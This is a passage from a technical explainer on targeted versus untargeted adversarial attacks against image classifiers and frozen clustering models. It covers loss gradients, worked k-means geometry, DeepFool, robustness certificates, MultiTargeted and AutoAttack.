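If the model gives the original class a probability of 0.9, the targeted gradient is nine times as long as the untargeted one. With PGD, both attacks still produce the same perturbation from the same starting point and with the same step size, unless a gradient rounds to zero. The length does matter if the attacker uses plain gradient steps. It also matters if the attacker adds a penalty on the size of the perturbation, because the two parts of the objective then compete.

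### Where each gradient fades

With three or more classes, the two cross-entropy gradients also become small at different times, one near the start of the attack and the other near the end. The table gives the length of the gradient with respect to the logits at three stages of an attack from class 1 to class 3. It includes descent on half the squared distance to e_3, where the half cancels a factor of 2 in the gradient.

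| Output vector | Untargeted cross-entropy | Targeted cross-entropy | Half squared distance to e_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.015, 0.005), the start | 0.025 | 1.40 | 0.029 |
| (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), a tie | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| (0.005, 0.015, 0.98), well inside the target region | 1.40 | 0.025 | 0.0008 |

Untargeted cross-entropy is weakest at the start, when the model gives the original class a probability close to 1. This can make a model look robust when it isn't. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 100 steps on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. Its logits were so far apart that almost every entry of the gradient rounded to exactly zero, and the attack was ineffective. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing any assignment,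 the same attack found many more adversarial examples.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a similar effect with Carlini and Wagner's attack on two small CIFAR-10 models. The attack always succeeded when its loss was computed from the logits, but its success rate fell to 88.62% on one model and 93.41% on the other when the loss was computed after the softmax. The second model was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to keep logits smaller, which may explain its smaller drop.

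Targeted cross-entropy has the opposite problem. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, give its derivative with respect to the target logit as −1 + p_t, which is close to −1 at the start and approaches 0 as p_t approaches 1. The gradient weakens too late to matter to an attacker who only wants to change a frozen model's assignment. When the target class t ties for first place, p_t is at most one half, so the derivative's magnitude is still at least one half.

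The fading gradient matters more to an attacker who wants t to win by a wide margin, for example so that the perturbation also works on another model. With two classes, p_t is already 0.998 when the target logit leads by 6. When Weng and colleagues attacked 50 images on ResNet-50, the target's lead grew quickly, then levelled off, and further steps lowered the leading logits together. They attribute this to the vanishing gradient. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because attacks of this kind usually use only the gradient's sign. The way the loss distributes its gradient among the competing classes may also matter.

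Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to minimise −z_t, whose derivative with respect to the target logit is always −1. But this loss doesn't depend on the other logits, and Weng and colleagues observed that minimising it raised some of them too. Their remedies keep the cross-entropy but shrink the logits inside it. One divides the logits by a fixed temperature T. With T = 5 and two classes, a target logit's lead of 10 shrinks to 2, so p_t in the loss is 0.88 rather than 0.99995. Another divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest. Once t leads, this keeps its probability in the loss at most about 0.73, however large its lead.

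The squared distance to e_t fades at both ends. The extra fading comes from the softmax, because a change in the logits hardly alters the probabilities when the model is nearly certain. The derivative of half the squared distance with respect to z_i is

p_i · (p_i − [i = t] − ‖p‖² + p_t)

where [i = t] is 1 for the target and 0 otherwise. The factor p_i makes the push on an unlikely target tiny. At the start of the attack in the table, descent on this loss moves the logits by (−0.024, 0.014, 0.010), whereas targeted cross-entropy moves them by (−0.98, −0.015, 0.995).

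The gradients differ in direction as well as length. Descent on the squared distance raises the logit of cluster 2 more than that of cluster 3, the target. Most of the distance comes from the 0.98 in the first entry and the missing 0.995 in the third, and at this point raising the second logit is a relatively easy way to lower the first entry. Taking the sign of the gradient would restore its strength but not correct this bias toward cluster 2. If the attacker can move the logits freely, the bias is temporary. At (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), for example, descent lowers the first two logits and raises the third, but an attack with a limited budget may end before reaching such a point.

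Chhabra and colleagues use the distance itself, not its square. The gradient keeps the same direction, but its length is divided by the current distance. At the start the distance is about 1.4, so the gradient is even shorter than the square's. Near e_t the distance is small, so the gradient shrinks more slowly than the square's. Unlike the untargeted distance, the targeted distance generally has a nonzero gradient at the unperturbed sample, so it doesn't need a random start. Even so, −log p_t seems the better default for a clustering model that returns soft memberships, because it needs the same information and its gradient is largest when the target is least likely.

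### The targeted margin

As in the untargeted case, neither the distance nor the cross-entropy reliably indicates whether the attack has succeeded. Suppose the target is cluster 3. The output (0.50, 0.02, 0.48) is a failure, while (0.31, 0.33, 0.36) is a success. Yet the failure has the smaller squared distance to e_3 (0.52 against 0.61) and the smaller cross-entropy (0.73 against 1.02).

Carlini and Wagner avoid this with a targeted version of the margin:

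f(x') = max( max_{j≠t} z_j(x') − z_t(x'), −κ )

The inner part is the best competing logit minus the target logit, and it is negative exactly when the model assigns x' to t. The constant κ, zero or positive, sets how far t must lead before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0 the loss stops falling at the decision boundary, while with κ = 5 it falls until the target logit leads every other logit by 5. Carlini and Wagner minimise the squared size of the perturbation plus a weight times f, and search for the smallest weight that makes the attack succeed. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) adds κ to this loss, so that it reaches zero when t has the required lead.

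Until t has that lead, descent on the margin raises z_t and lowers the strongest competing logit at equal rates. At p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with target class 3, the descent direction in the logits is (−1, 0, 1). If class 2 later overtakes class 1, the direction becomes (0, −1, 1). The untargeted and targeted margins have very similar formulas. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) trains a generator to minimise either one. Its untargeted loss is the true class's score minus the highest other score, and its targeted loss is the highest non-target score minus the target's.

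A targeted attack succeeds only if z_t exceeds all k − 1 other logits, not just z_c. Suppose c = 1, t = 3, and an attack changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (0.5, 1.5, 1). Then z_t exceeds z_c, but the sample is assigned to class 2. This is still enough for an untargeted attack, which only requires at least one other logit to exceed z_c.

Some losses with "targeted" in their name optimize only for the weaker condition. Croce and Hein's targeted loss divides z_t − z_c by a measure of how spread out the largest logits are, so rescaling the logits does not change it. The numerator leaves out all classes other than t and c. This suits their purpose of finding any misclassification by trying several targets, but someone who needs the sample to be assigned to t should check the assignment separately.

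Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses, including this margin, on 1,000 random MNIST samples. The three losses that used probabilities directly succeeded in 44%, 44% and 55% of cases when targets were drawn at random and pixels were kept in range with the method they eventually adopted. The other four, which used logits or the logarithm of a probability, always succeeded under the same conditions. The first three did worse because the derivative of p_t with respect to z_t is p_t(1 − p_t), which is almost zero when the target is unlikely. Taking the logarithm removes the factor p_t.

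In Carlini and Wagner's tests, attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average Euclidean perturbation of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss. They argue that the gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image and then grows enormously, so no single weight on the loss suits the whole attack. That is true of a loss linear in p_t, but the gradient of −log p_t is strongest at the start. Another of their seven losses seems to be −log(2p_t), allowing for a misprint. This differs from −log p_t only by a constant, yet it needed an average perturbation of only 3.58. The function they tested as cross-entropy was therefore probably not −log p_t, so I would not count the 4.35 against the usual targeted cross-entropy.

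### Choosing the target

Sometimes the attacker's purpose determines t, as when someone wants to impersonate a particular colleague. With a clustering model, the attacker must first find which output corresponds to the desired group. They can do this by submitting a few typical members and noting their assignments, since the numbering of a frozen model does not change.

To measure how vulnerable a model is, researchers need a rule for choosing targets. Carlini and Wagner draw t uniformly from the incorrect classes for their average case. They also attack every incorrect class and report the easiest and the hardest. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they sample 100 targets instead to save time.

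Targeting the runner-up, the class with the second-largest probability on the clean sample, is the choice closest to an untargeted attack. The target stays fixed even if another class overtakes it during the attack, whereas an untargeted margin attack can switch to the new class. The runner-up may not be the easiest target, since the logit of a less probable class may respond more strongly to changes in the pixels.

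Kurakin and colleagues target the class with the lowest probability on the clean image, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so the errors are more striking, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane. Their attack works like PGD without the random start, and uses steps of 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For a budget of 8, it takes 10 steps.

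On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this attack made the Inception v3 classifier misclassify most images even with fairly small budgets. However, Kurakin and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy, which counts any wrong class as a success, so these figures do not show how often the classifier assigned images to the least likely class.

The untargeted distance loss is largest at the corner for the least likely class, so choosing that class as the target makes explicit what was implicit in the untargeted loss. The choice of targeted loss also matters most under this rule. If the target starts with a probability of one in a million and the model is nearly certain of the original class, half the squared distance pushes the target logit up by only about two millionths, while cross-entropy pushes it up by almost 1.

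For clusterings, the rule for choosing t can also determine the reported score, because NMI does not change if the targets only renumber the clusters. If ten clusters of equal size match ten classes exactly, and the attacker moves each sample to a different cluster at random, NMI falls to about 0.05. The targeted success rate can be 100% in both cases, so a study of targeted attacks on clusterings should report that rate, NMI and the rule for choosing t.

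### Losses and success tests compared

In the table below, M is the output vector before the attack, and p and z are the output vector and logits after it. There are k classes or clusters, and logarithms are natural. An untargeted attack succeeds if argmax_j p_j ≠ c, and a targeted attack succeeds if argmax_j p_j = t. The last column shows what can be inferred about success from the loss alone, ignoring ties.

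| Attack | Loss | Direction | What the loss reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | −log p_c | maximise | success above log k, failure below log 2 |
| Untargeted | ‖M − p‖ | maximise | depends on M |
| Untargeted | max_{j≠c} z_j − z_c | maximise | success exactly when positive |
| Targeted | −log p_t | minimise | success below log 2, failure above log k |
| Targeted | ‖e_t − p‖² | minimise | success below 1/2, failure above 1 − 1/k |
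| Targeted | −z_t | minimise | nothing without the other logits |
| Targeted | max_{j≠t} z_j − z_t | minimise | success exactly when negative |

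## Distance to the nearest boundary and distance to a chosen region

A good loss helps an attacker search, but it cannot find a perturbation that the budget rules out. What the budget allows depends on how far the sample is from the regions it has to reach. For a frozen model, let r_t(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that moves x into the target region of t:

r_t(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to argmax_j p_j(x + δ) = t

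A tie counts as success here, so the smallest perturbation ends exactly on a decision boundary and a real attack has to go very slightly further. If c is the original assignment, the smallest untargeted perturbation is

r(x) = min_{t≠c} r_t(x)

This holds because a sample that leaves c must land in the region of some other t, which takes a perturbation of at least r_t(x). Conversely, the smallest perturbation that reaches the nearest of those regions is a successful untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner make the same point in a footnote, describing an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result.

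Suppose that optimisation is perfect, so an attack finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists within the budget ε. The untargeted attack then succeeds on x if r_t(x) is at most ε for at least one t, while an attack targeting a particular t succeeds only if r_t(x) is at most ε for that t. On the same samples, with the same norm and budget, the untargeted success rate U is therefore at least as high as the targeted one. If U is lower in an experiment, the untargeted attack has missed perturbations that exist.

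There is also a limit in the other direction. Let A be the success rate when the attacker draws t at random from the k − 1 other classes. A sample that is vulnerable to the untargeted attack has at least one reachable target and at most k − 1, so

A ≤ U ≤ (k − 1) · A

With ten classes, an attack with a 5% success rate on random targets could have an untargeted success rate anywhere from 5% to 45%. With 1,000 classes and a targeted rate of 0.1%, the untargeted rate could be as high as 99.9%. A low success rate on random targets is therefore weak evidence of robustness when there are many classes.

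The gap between the two rates also depends on the budget. It is zero when ε is too small to reach any other region or large enough to reach all of them. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, avoid relying on a single budget by estimating the smallest untargeted perturbation for each sample and plotting the share of samples that remain correctly classified at every ε. The curves of different models can cross, so rankings can change with ε. In the Euclidean ranking, 17 defended CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places when ε was moved away from the usual reference value.

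### An example with three centroids

In this example, a frozen k-means model in two dimensions has centroids c1 = (0, 0), c2 = (4, 0) and c3 = (6, 6), and the sample x = (1, 0) belongs to cluster 1. For each pair of centroids, the points equidistant from both form a line. In coordinates (u, v), the three lines are as follows.

| Equidistant from | Line | Distance from x | Nearest point to x | Closest centroid there |
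|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 and c2 | u = 2 | 1.00 | (2, 0) | c1 and c2 tie |
| c1 and c3 | u + v = 6 | 3.54 | (3.5, 2.5) | c2 |
| c2 and c3 | u + 3v = 14 | 4.11 | (2.3, 3.9) | c2 and c3 tie |

The untargeted distance is 1.00, from x to the boundary with cluster 2. A targeted attack on cluster 3 must reach a point at least as close to c3 as to both other centroids, which means u + v ≥ 6 and u + 3v ≥ 14. The nearest such point to x is (2.3, 3.9), so r_3(x) = 4.11. Measuring only to the line equidistant from c1 and c3 gives 3.54, which is too small. The nearest point on that line, (3.5, 2.5), is 4.30 from both c1 and c3 but only 2.55 from c2, so the model assigns it to cluster 2.

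That point lies on the boundary between clusters 2 and 3, although the sample started in cluster 1. The shortest targeted attack can therefore end on a boundary between two clusters that did not originally contain the sample. On the straight path to that point, the sample leaves cluster 1 at (2, 3) and crosses part of cluster 2 before it reaches cluster 3.

With a budget of 2, an untargeted attack and a targeted attack on cluster 2 both succeed, but an attack on cluster 3 must fail whatever loss or optimiser the attacker uses. An attack on cluster 3 still fails with a budget of 3.8, although someone who measured only along the line between c1 and c3 would expect it to succeed.

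The untargeted attack escapes this complication. As the sample moves straight towards the nearest of the lines that involve c1, it cannot cross any of the others first, because they are all at least as far away. When it arrives, c1 is therefore still tied for closest, and the point is on a real boundary of cluster 1. An untargeted attacker needs only the k − 1 lines that involve the original centroid, whereas a targeted attacker has to compare the target with every other centroid at once:

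(c_t − c_j) · δ ≥ (‖x − c_t‖² − ‖x − c_j‖²) / 2 for every j ≠ t

Finding the shortest δ that satisfies these conditions is a convex quadratic programme, which computers can solve exactly in polynomial time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same approach for models that give an input the label of the closest stored example. Frozen k-means works the same way, with centroids as the stored examples. The paper also shows that an earlier method, which searched only along straight lines from the sample to stored examples of other classes, can give an answer arbitrarily far from the best one. In the example, a straight path towards c3 enters cluster 3 after a distance of 4.41, about 7% further than necessary.

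For x, the largest of the distances to the lines that involve c3 equals the distance to cluster 3, but in general it is only a lower bound. For a sample at (0, 0), the distances to these lines are 4.24 and 4.43, but neither line's nearest point lies in cluster 3. The nearest point in cluster 3 is the corner (2, 4), where all three clusters meet, at a distance of 4.47. In high dimensions, the nearest point is normally at a corner of this kind. When Wang and colleagues solved 100 such problems on MNIST, the nearest point lay on average where about 50 equidistant planes meet.

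They had to move an input out of a class made up of many stored examples, so even an untargeted attack had to satisfy several conditions. The same happens in clustering when the evaluation counts classes and two clusters share one. If clusters 1 and 2 both consist mostly of dogs, x has to move only 1.00 to change clusters but 4.11 to be counted as an error.

### Linear classifiers and DeepFool

Frozen k-means is a linear classifier in disguise. The closest centroid is the one with the largest −‖x − c_j‖². Expanding this and dropping ‖x‖², which is the same for every cluster, leaves the linear score 2c_j · x − ‖c_j‖². The geometry of the example therefore carries over to any classifier with logits z_j(x) = w_j · x + b_j. The distance from x to the plane on which j ties with the original class c is

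(z_c(x) − z_j(x)) / ‖w_j − w_c‖₂

and the untargeted distance is the smallest of these values. In the example, the scores of the three clusters at x are 0, −8 and −60, and the denominators are 8 for cluster 2 and 16.97 for cluster 3, which gives 1.00 and 3.54 again. The denominator is the reason why the runner-up may not be the easiest target. A rival that trails by 2 is 2 away if the denominator is 1, while a rival that trails by 3 is only 0.75 away if the denominator is 4.

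A neural network's boundaries are curved, but a linear approximation is often good close to the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turn this into an untargeted attack that repeats the linear calculation:

1. At the current point x_i, compute for each rival j the gap g_j = z_j(x_i) − z_c(x_i) and the difference in gradients v_j = ∇z_j(x_i) − ∇z_c(x_i).
2. Choose the rival l with the smallest |g_j| / ‖v_j‖₂, which is the estimated distance to its boundary.
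3. Move the sample by (|g_l| / ‖v_l‖₂²) · v_l, the shortest step to that estimated boundary.
4. Stop if the assignment has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply it by 1.02 so that the sample crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it. The class c stays fixed, but l can change from one step to the next. For the maximum norm, the attack divides the gap by the sum of the absolute entries of v_l and moves every coordinate by that amount.

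On a linear model, DeepFool finds the shortest untargeted perturbation in one step, apart from the extra 2%. On a curved model it has no such guarantee, because each step is the shortest only from the current point, and several such steps need not add up to the shortest route from x. DeepFool's designers acknowledged this but believed the results to be good approximations. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. Part of that difference arises because the fast gradient sign method optimises for the maximum norm, and because the comparison used one ε for all images, chosen so that 90% were misclassified.

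*Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a targeted version of DeepFool that always moves towards the chosen class. This version can get stuck, even on a linear model, if each step still compares the target with the original class. In the k-means example, the first step towards cluster 3 leads to (3.5, 2.5), which is equally far from the centres of clusters 1 and 3 but closer to the centre of cluster 2. Because the distances to centres 1 and 3 are equal, the next step has length zero. Multiplying the perturbation by 1.02 still leaves the sample in cluster 2.

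The attacker can fix this by comparing the target with the cluster the point is currently in, as the targeted margin loss does. The second step then goes from (3.5, 2.5) to (3.8, 3.4), which is in cluster 3. The total perturbation is 4.40, which is 7% longer than the 4.11 found by the quadratic programme, because the first step went towards the wrong boundary.

### How much further away are chosen classes?

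In real networks, the difference between r and r_t depends heavily on the target. Carlini and Wagner measured it in 2016 on undefended networks, so their figures describe ordinary training at that time. They used 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives the average perturbation for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Measure | Easiest | Average | Hardest |
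|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean norm | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean norm | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST | maximum norm | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | maximum norm | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | maximum norm | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | pixels changed | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels changed | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
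| ImageNet | pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

In the Euclidean norm, the hardest target needed a perturbation about 1.9 times as large as the easiest on MNIST, 3 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 7 times as large on ImageNet. The ratio also depends on how the perturbation is measured. On ImageNet it was 2.5 in the maximum norm and more than 100 in the number of pixels changed.

The CIFAR-10 ratio is probably somewhat too high. The network was only 80% accurate, and Carlini and Wagner point out that the easiest target needs no perturbation when the model is already wrong. If the average of 0.17 includes zeros for a fifth of the images, the average for the rest is about 0.21, and the ratio falls to 2.4. For ImageNet they used only correctly classified images, but it is unclear what the outer columns of their table contain. They describe them in the text as the easiest and hardest of 100 random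 targets, and label them "Untargeted" and "Least Likely" in the table. If the text is right, the range over all 999 targets is probably wider.

More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained classifiers on three image collections, each at four resolutions, and attacked the most robust model in each case, which was nearly always one trained on adversarial examples. They report the mean squared error at which 90% of attacks succeed. Since this is a squared distance, the table gives the square roots of their ratios. The first number in each cell compares the average target with an untargeted attack, and the second compares the hardest target class with an untargeted attack.

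| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 15 kinds of seed | 2.0 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 1.5 / 1.7 | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| Food-30, 30 dishes | 1.9 / 2.3 | 1.8 / 2.2 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 2.1 |
| ResynthDB, 10 image generators | 1.9 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 1.8 | 1.6 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 2.5 |

On these models, targeted attacks needed perturbations 1.5 to 2 times as large as untargeted attacks on average, and at most about 2.5 times as large for the hardest class. The hardest-class figure is not directly comparable with Carlini and Wagner's, because they picked the hardest target separately for each image. Even the average ratio may be too high, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size for the untargeted attack but fixed it for the targeted one.

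They conclude that both kinds of attack get easier at higher resolution and that the difference between them shrinks. This conclusion depends on dividing the squared perturbation by the number of pixel values. On Food-30, the untargeted mean squared error fell from 0.000315 at the lowest resolution to 0.0000566 at the highest, but the Euclidean norm over the whole image rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. For the average target, the norm rose from about 3.7 to 8.5, so the difference between the two attacks grew from 1.7 to 3.2. Their claim holds for the change per pixel but would be wrong for an attacker whose budget limits the total Euclidean norm.

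Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also give a geometric argument for why the targeted penalty might be small. If each class spreads smoothly over the cube of all possible images, and every target region fills at least a fraction V of the cube, then almost every image lies close to every region. A small V adds only about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the distance their proof guarantees. For V = 0.01 this is 1.2, regardless of the number of pixels. In their own images, however, they found that each class occupies a minute part of the cube, so the guarantee gives no useful bound for real data.

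### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

Every distance in both of those tables comes from an attack, so it is only an upper bound. If an attack reaches t with a perturbation of size 0.5, then r_t(x) is at most 0.5, but a better attack might need only 0.3. On the same networks, Carlini and Wagner reduced the average untargeted perturbation from DeepFool's 2.11 to 1.36 on MNIST and from 0.85 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Their own distances were not all minimal either, since an older iterative gradient sign attack averaged 0.0078 against their 0.0092 for the easiest CIFAR-10 target in the maximum norm.

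A failed attack provides no bound on the distance, because a perturbation may exist that the attack did not find. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks robust, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Those attacks failed largely because the gradients rounded to zero, as they did on the defended classifier that Croce and Hein tested. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks through the logits and succeeded on every image. For the average target, the Euclidean perturbation was 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 without distillation, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33.

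A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can succeed, so it gives a lower bound on the distance. For nearest-neighbour models that use a single closest example, Wang and colleagues can make the lower and upper bounds equal, which gives the exact distance. This is much harder for neural networks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did it for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images and all nine incorrect targets, they started from the perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack had found and used a verification program to check whether a smaller one existed. By repeatedly halving the interval between the known bounds, they located the minimum to within 0.001.

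In the maximum norm, the program finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In these, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minima averaged 0.038, an average improvement of 11.6% per case. In many instances, though, the minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack had found. Gradient descent had initially moved away from the best solution and ended in a local minimum, and random starting points did not help much. These figures may understate the attack's error, because the unfinished cases had larger perturbations and could have larger errors.

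Carlini and colleagues also found that when the attack did badly on one target, it often did badly on other targets for the same image. Attacking every target and keeping the smallest distance found gives a valid upper bound on r, but if the same poor starting direction spoils most of the attacks, the extra targets improve the bound less than they would if the attacks failed independently.

A successful attack on one target also gives an upper bound on the untargeted distance, but a successful untargeted attack gives an upper bound only on the distance to the class it reached. Certificates instead carry over from the untargeted goal to the targeted one. A proof that the sample cannot leave c within a budget of 0.5 rules out every target at that budget, but a proof that it cannot reach t does not rule out the other classes. In the k-means example, one can prove that a budget of 4 never reaches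 cluster 3, even though a budget of 1 is enough to leave cluster 1.

Verification programs for larger networks usually fix the budget and check how small the original class's lead over its rivals can become. If they prove that the lead stays positive, the distance is greater than the budget. Many of them keep the calculation manageable by replacing the network with a simpler approximation that can only underestimate the lead. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) points out that all such methods based on convex approximations become loose once the Euclidean budget is large enough. Attacks can also give loose bounds. *E-Globe* (2026) reports that, on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the bounds from PGD were often more than 0.2 from the optimum, while those from E-Globe's optimiser were within 0.005. A sample can therefore resist every available attack and still have no certificate, which leaves its true distance unknown.

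## Using targeted attacks to test untargeted robustness

An untargeted attack can miss an adversarial perturbation because its gradient may lead towards a class that it cannot reach within the perturbation budget. A more thorough test runs a targeted attack towards each of the other classes and counts the sample as vulnerable if any of them succeeds.

### Stuck on the wrong class

Let y be the correct class of a sample, which the model also assigns before the attack, and let classes 2 and 3 be its rivals. The attacker controls two numbers, δ_1 and δ_2, under a Euclidean budget of 1. Suppose the logits depend on them as follows:

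z_2 − z_y = −1 + 0.5δ_1

z_3 − z_y = −2 + 4δ_2

Class 2 has the second-highest score, but no perturbation within the budget can make it the predicted class, because using the whole budget on δ_1 only reduces its deficit to 0.5. Class 3 starts with a larger deficit but ties with the top class at δ_2 = 0.5, which uses half the budget.

The untargeted margin is the larger of the two differences. At the clean sample, this is the difference for class 2, so the gradient is (0.5, 0) and the attack never changes δ_2. It moves to (1, 0), where the margin is −0.5. Every further step leaves the budget, and the projection returns the sample to (1, 0), so more steps or a different step size would not help. An attack that maximises z_3 − z_y has the gradient (0, 4) and succeeds once δ_2 exceeds 0.5.

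The problem comes from taking the maximum over classes before searching over perturbations. Each difference is linear in δ, so gradient ascent on it alone reaches its maximum within the budget. The larger of two linear functions is not linear and can have several local maxima, such as (1, 0). Searching once per class and taking the maximum at the end gives the same answer in principle, and it keeps gradient ascent from stopping at a lower local maximum.

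The margin loss fails here, but cross-entropy, another untargeted loss, succeeds because it weights each rival class by its probability. At the clean sample, the probabilities of y, 2 and 3 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the last two by the slopes 0.5 and 4 gives a gradient of (0.12, 0.36). The component towards class 3 is almost three times as large as the other, so the attack succeeds. But cross-entropy can fail similarly when the vulnerable class starts much further behind. If the second equation were z_3 − z_y = −8 + 10δ_2, class 3 would still be within reach, at δ_2 = 0.8, but its initial probability would be only about 0.0002. Cross-entropy ascent in small steps from the clean sample would then end near (1, 0.01) and fail.

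Random restarts are the usual remedy. In the original example, the margin attack succeeds from any starting point where class 3 is already the stronger rival. These points cover about 34% of the disc of allowed perturbations, so nine random starts would find the failure about 98% of the time. Two targeted runs, one at each rival, are certain to find it.

### Aiming at each class in turn

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned this idea into an attack called MultiTargeted. It is ordinary PGD, except that each restart maximises the loss

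z_t − z_y

for a different class t. The first restart aims at one incorrect class, the next at another, and the schedule begins again once it has covered them all. With ten classes, 180 restarts give 20 random starting points per target. When there are too many classes to try, the attacker can restrict the schedule to those with the highest logits.

The goal is still untargeted, so a run that misses its target t but ends in another incorrect class counts as a success. The same schedule would also work for a frozen clustering model, with the sample's original cluster in place of y.

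Gowal and colleagues prove that if the logits are linear within the budget and the set of allowed perturbations is convex, one run targeting each incorrect class always finds the best attack. To see how often plain PGD falls short, they generated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. With two restarts, plain PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had a successful perturbation. It always succeeded when both incorrect classes were reachable, but succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one was. Good classifiers tend to leave few classes within reach, so plain PGD is most likely to overstate robustness on the models that are hardest to attack.

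The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, which aren't linear. Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which plain PGD does better than MultiTargeted and cases in which it does worse. They expected MultiTargeted to do well on networks that are almost linear near each image. Earlier work had found that adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images, behave this way.

### Do plain restarts do as well?

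MultiTargeted uses many runs, so Gowal and colleagues gave plain PGD the same number to make the test fair. They also tuned plain PGD's optimiser, step size and loss by grid search for each model, while leaving MultiTargeted's settings fixed. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Every run had 1,000 steps. The first and third models come from public challenges set by the research group MadryLab, and Gowal and colleagues trained the last two.

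| Model | Maximum-norm budget | Runs per image | Plain PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MadryLab | 8/255 | 180 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 180 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, MadryLab | 0.3 | 1,800 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| MNIST, larger model | 0.3 | 180 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, smaller model | 0.3 | 180 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

With equal computation, MultiTargeted was only slightly stronger than plain PGD on CIFAR-10. It broke about 46 more of the 10,000 test images on one model and 63 more on the other. It was also the stronger attack on two other CIFAR-10 networks, one of them 106 layers deep. Plain PGD stopped improving as Gowal and colleagues added restarts, which suggests that for some images hardly any starting point leads to the vulnerable class.

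Plain restarts did better than MultiTargeted on two of the three MNIST models. Gowal and colleagues measured how much the gradients of the logits varied within the budget and found that these two models were less linear than the smaller MNIST network, where MultiTargeted did better. On a strongly curved model, a search for a single class can get stuck, so the runs are better used on new starting points for one loss. This explanation fits the results, though three MNIST models are few to test it on.

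The gain can still change a comparison between models. Gowal and colleagues attacked three ImageNet networks trained on random-target attacks with a budget of 16/255. One was a standard ResNet-152, and another added blocks meant to remove noise from its internal features. The denoising network appeared more robust than the ResNet-152 under plain PGD, but the two appeared equally robust under MultiTargeted. On all three networks, MultiTargeted beat plain PGD with the same computation even when it targeted only the two highest-scoring incorrect classes.

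Changing the loss during a run can also get an attack out of the trap. At the stuck point (1, 0) in the example, the cross-entropy gradient is about (0.17, 0.31), so switching to cross-entropy would free the attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested this without targets. Combining cross-entropy with the margin in a single run lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 percentage points on average, and using a rescaled margin instead lowered it by 1.39. Some of the benefit of targeted runs may therefore come from using several losses rather than from the targets themselves.

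### The targeted runs inside AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included targeted attacks in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

| Part | What it optimises | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, untargeted | cross-entropy on the correct class | 1 run of 100 steps |
| AutoPGD, targeted | a rescaled z_t − z_y | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
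| FAB, targeted | the size of the perturbation needed to cross the boundary with t | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | the output scores, by random search without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

The targets are the nine incorrect classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 these are all the incorrect classes, but on ImageNet 990 others are left out. A class with a low initial score and a steep response, like class 3 in the example, could be left out, although the other parts of AutoAttack may still find it.

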